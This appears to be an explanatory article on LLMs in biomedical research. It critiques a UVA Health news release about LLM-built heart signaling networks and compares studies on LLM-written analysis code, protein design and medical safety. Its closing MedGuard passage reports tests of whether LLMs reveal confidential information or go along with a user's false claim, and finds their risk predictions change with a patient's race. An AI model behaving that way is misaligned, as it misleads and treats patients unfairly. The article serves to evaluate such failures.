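An LLM might propose that the calcium-responsive enzyme CaMKII activates CREB in heart-muscle cells. Van de Graaf and colleagues found links missing from the growth network, including one between these two proteins.

The biologist first looks for a source. If the LLM gives a PubMed ID, they open the paper to see whether it reports an experiment on CaMKII and CREB or only repeats a claim made elsewhere. If the ID is wrong, they search for the two proteins by name before rejecting the link. They should also look for a second, independent study, as Rogers and colleagues required for additions to the fibroblast network.

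To show that CaMKII acts on CREB, researchers need to change CaMKII and measure CREB. If they only add a hormone and see both proteins become active, CREB might act on CaMKII, or a third molecule might activate both. Evidence that purified CaMKII attaches a phosphate group to purified CREB would show that the link is direct.

The phosphate group can activate CREB in one position and inhibit it in another, so its presence alone doesn't determine the sign. The biologist needs an experiment that shows whether the genes controlled by CREB become more or less active.

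The link must also exist in the right type of cell. *Context-independent essential regulatory interactions for apoptosis and hypertrophy* records the cell line and other conditions of each experiment, and the biologist should do the same. If all the evidence comes from nerve cells, they could mark the link as provisional until they find support in heart muscle.

Finally, the biologist adds the link to the simulation and looks at what changes. In this example, protein kinase A (PKA) already activates CREB, each active enzyme has an activity of 0.645, and each reaction has a weight of 0.9. The table shows the activity of CREB:

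| Active enzymes | No new link | CaMKII activates CREB (OR) | CaMKII inhibits CREB (AND NOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKA only | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| CaMKII only | 0 | 0.593 | 0 |
| Both | 0.593 | 0.834 | 0.202 |

An experiment that activates only PKA can't distinguish the three versions, but activating CaMKII as well can, because this leaves CREB unchanged, raises it or lowers it, depending on the version.

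The biologist can then rescore the network on published experiments, but a higher score alone isn't a good reason to keep the link. In the test by Khalilimeybodi and colleagues, 2.7% of the arbitrary links, or about 300, raised the growth network's score, though they were chosen without any evidence that they exist. The CaMKII–CREB link had support from a database as well. If a well-supported link lowers the score, the biologist should check the logical rule and the neighboring links before removing it, since the error may be there.

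## Did the news release describe the study accurately, and how far do the findings reach?

Barney's news release for UVA Health correctly reports the main result, that the LLMs reproduced many known reactions but the predictions based on those reactions were mostly wrong. Barney also describes the three heart networks correctly and notes that the LLMs did better on signals common to most cells than on those specific to heart cells. However, some of the wording is misleading, and the release omits facts readers need to judge the numbers.

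### Who made the predictions?

Barney writes that the models predicted cells' responses correctly "less than a third of the time". The predictions came from simulations of the LLMs' pruned networks, not from the LLMs themselves. The study has no data on how often Claude is right when asked directly how a heart cell responds to a drug, though a reader of the release could easily conclude that it would be wrong two times out of three.

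The phrase also slightly understates the best network's result, which was 38 matches in 114 experiments, or exactly a third. Further down, Barney gives the correct range of 6–33% but omits the scores for the curated networks (77–95%) and for random guessing (about a third). A reader might assume that guessing would get half right, as with a coin toss.

Barney describes the perturbations as disruptions to normal processes, "the drivers of disease", but many were ordinary signals, such as hormones. The highest score, 33%, came from experiments that included no blocked proteins.

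### "Up to 65%"

Barney gives only the top of the range for the reactions, "up to 65%". The bottom is 24%, and the top probably comes from a single run out of 90, so someone who runs the prompt once should expect less.

Leaving out the lower end also makes the contrast with the predictions look clearer than it was, since the ranges for recall (24–65%) and perturbation accuracy (6–33%) overlap. But the contrast holds within each of the three networks, where even the lowest recall was higher than the highest perturbation accuracy.

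Barney then writes that the researchers call the simulations "moderately" accurate, though two paragraphs later the release gives scores of 6–33% for the simulations' predictions. Tewari and colleagues use "moderate accuracy" for the networks, not the simulations. Barney probably meant the lists of reactions, because the sentence follows the 65% figure.

The comparison with a "parts catalog" is a more important error. Barney writes that the LLMs were reasonably good at knowing this catalog, but the researchers gave them the list of parts. The LLMs had to work out how the parts connect, so a wiring diagram would be a better comparison.

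### What the release leaves out

The news release's account of the findings doesn't mention the bacterial network, where recall was highest but most of the simulated bacteria couldn't grow. Including this result would have added support for both parts of the headline phrase "Promise, Pitfalls for Biomedical Research".

Barney names GPT, Gemini and Claude but gives no version numbers. Readers in September could have assumed the scores applied to the products they were using, although Google had withdrawn the tested version of Gemini six months earlier.

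Barney also doesn't mention that Saucerman helped create the three heart networks, and refers only to reactions "previously identified by human curation". That wording makes the curation sound more independent than it was.

Some statements in the release are opinions or forecasts that the study didn't test. Barney writes that the results suggest LLMs are poised to become an invaluable research tool under close human oversight. That may well be true, but the team didn't measure whether an LLM saves a biologist time, and nobody corrected the LLMs' networks by hand to see how much that improved them.

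Barney also quotes the team as calling for "rigorous human-created platforms" to organize and check what the models produce. The paper ends with a similar call for rigorous platforms but doesn't use the words "human-created", which may come from an interview. The addition changes the meaning, because Tewari and colleagues suggest that AI agents could do some of the reviewing.

### The researchers' own views

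Saucerman told UVA Health that general-purpose LLMs can now find key parts of a cell's communication networks, but that gaps in their knowledge prevent accurate predictions about drugs or gene mutations. "They still need help from humans," he said. He also thinks LLMs are improving quickly and could eventually help researchers understand biological systems much better. His explanation for the wrong predictions agrees with the paper. The evidence for quick improvement is weaker, because the team changed more than the LLMs between its two runs.

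Jeevan Tewari emphasized the difference between generic signals, which the LLMs often identified correctly, and relationships specific to certain types of heart cell. This is the most useful biological detail in the release because it shows where an LLM's network is likely to have gaps. In the paper, however, cell-specific reactions are only a possible reason for the gaps.

Benjamin Dahl was more concerned with how scientists use AI. He hopes the work will lead people to do more research into the accuracy of LLMs instead of applying them to new areas without checking them first. He said AI "isn't a magic wand" but a tool that scientists should use carefully and keep testing. The study supports the need for testing, since a biologist who looked only at the textbook pathways in these networks would have had little reason to expect such poor predictions.

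### Press coverage

Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases, posted the text the same day under its original headline. No news outlet appears to have reported on the study independently, so the only public comments from scientists unconnected to it seem to be those of eLife's reviewers. The study's journal page lists 496 views and 25 downloads across all versions. The release's mistakes have therefore probably not spread far, but few people seem to have read the paper that would correct them.

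### Writing code to analyze data

The headline refers to biomedical research as a whole, but the study tested only how well LLMs recall known reactions and organize them into a network. The researchers didn't ask the LLMs to design an experiment, analyze data or advise a patient. Other work published in 2026 shows that LLMs' results depend heavily on the task.

In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write programs to analyze pregnancy data. The data came from the DREAM challenges, contests in which teams from around the world build prediction models and the organizers score them on data the teams haven't seen. For each task and programming language, each LLM got a single prompt describing the data and the outcome to predict. The researchers ran the resulting code without repairing it.

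Four of the eight LLMs produced no working code at all. Some programs tried to load software packages that don't exist, and others failed to download the data. The best LLM, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, completed seven of its eight attempts. Sarwal and colleagues compared the most accurate LLM-written model for each task with the human entries:

| Task | Measure | Best LLM-written model | Median human team | Best human team |
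|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy, from RNA in blood | Error in weeks | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Stage of pregnancy, from chemical marks on placental DNA | Error in weeks | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | AUROC | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

Lower error and higher AUROC are better, and an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Sarwal and colleagues conclude that the best LLM-written models matched or exceeded the median team on all four tasks. This is less impressive for preterm birth, where the median team barely did better than chance. The comparison also sets the best of several LLMs against a typical human team. However, the human teams had advantages in three of the tasks, such as extra information about the patients or several attempts with feedback on the test data.

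The placenta result is more impressive. Two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, wrote programs that beat the winning human team's model on data with about 350,000 measurements per sample. Both programs used ridge regression, a standard method that keeps a model with many inputs from relying too heavily on any one of them. The winning team had built a more complicated model in several stages.

These LLMs were older than the ones in the UVA study, so their success probably has more to do with the task than with the models. To write the program, an LLM needs to know which statistical method suits the data, but not how the placenta ages, because the program learns that from the measurements. In the UVA study, the LLM had to supply every link itself. It is also obvious when code doesn't run, but not when a signaling network is missing a link.

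According to Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*, a graduate student and a high school student did the LLM work and had results in about three months. The article makes a small mistake in crediting o3-mini with beating the human teams on the placenta task, since Sarwal and colleagues credit the other two LLMs.

Live Science also describes a study from *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that bears on Saucerman's remark about human help. Researchers gave LLMs 293 coding tasks from 39 published biomedical studies. The LLMs' accuracy was below 40% when they planned the work themselves, and 74% when they wrote a step-by-step plan that a human researcher reviewed before they wrote any code. Some of the gain may come from writing the plan rather than from the review, but this is still more direct evidence for human oversight than anything in the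 UVA study.

### Designing proteins

LLMs have also done well at designing binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

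Anthropic had announced similar work in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude's designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets and that 22–35% of the designs bound, depending on the setup. Anthropic considers 10–15% typical for the field. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Anthropic's rates and the other company's don't show which LLM is better, because the targets and methods differed.

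A rate of 11% is a much better result than the 33% of experiments that the best UVA network matched, because a protein chosen at random would almost never bind to a particular target, while 33% was no better than guessing. As with the Virtual Lab's nanobodies, a laboratory can also test the designs and discard the failures.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also describes a data analysis task. Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw measurements of chemical compounds and a two-sentence prompt, and returned finished analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, while the laboratory's figure was 96.33%. Anthropic notes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where people can check the results fairly quickly. Signaling networks take longer to check because someone first has to collect or perform many experiments on the right kind of cell.

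### Patient care

Readers could confuse the UVA Health announcement with a news story four weeks later about another study. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes work involving Aidong Zhang, a UVA computer scientist, on whether LLMs are safe to use with patients. It also ends with a call for human oversight, but the researchers asked different questions.

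Zhang and colleagues built a test called MedGuard, with 1,000 questions on fairness, privacy, truthfulness and two kinds of reliability, and gave it to 16 LLMs. Some questions checked whether an LLM would reveal confidential information or go along with a user's false claim. Others described the same patient several times, changing only the sex, race or ethnicity, and asked for the risk of death or the expected cost of care. An LLM passed these if its prediction stayed the same.

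The LLMs did worst when the patient's race changed, with an average score of 0.11, and none scored above 0.5. They consistently did better on ordinary medical knowledge questions than on these safety questions. Adding instructions to behave safely helped only a little and not reliably. Five medical professionals who answered 200 of the questions scored higher on average than the four LLMs chosen for comparison. A hospital deciding whether to let an LLM advise patients would learn more from these results than from the heart-cell networks.
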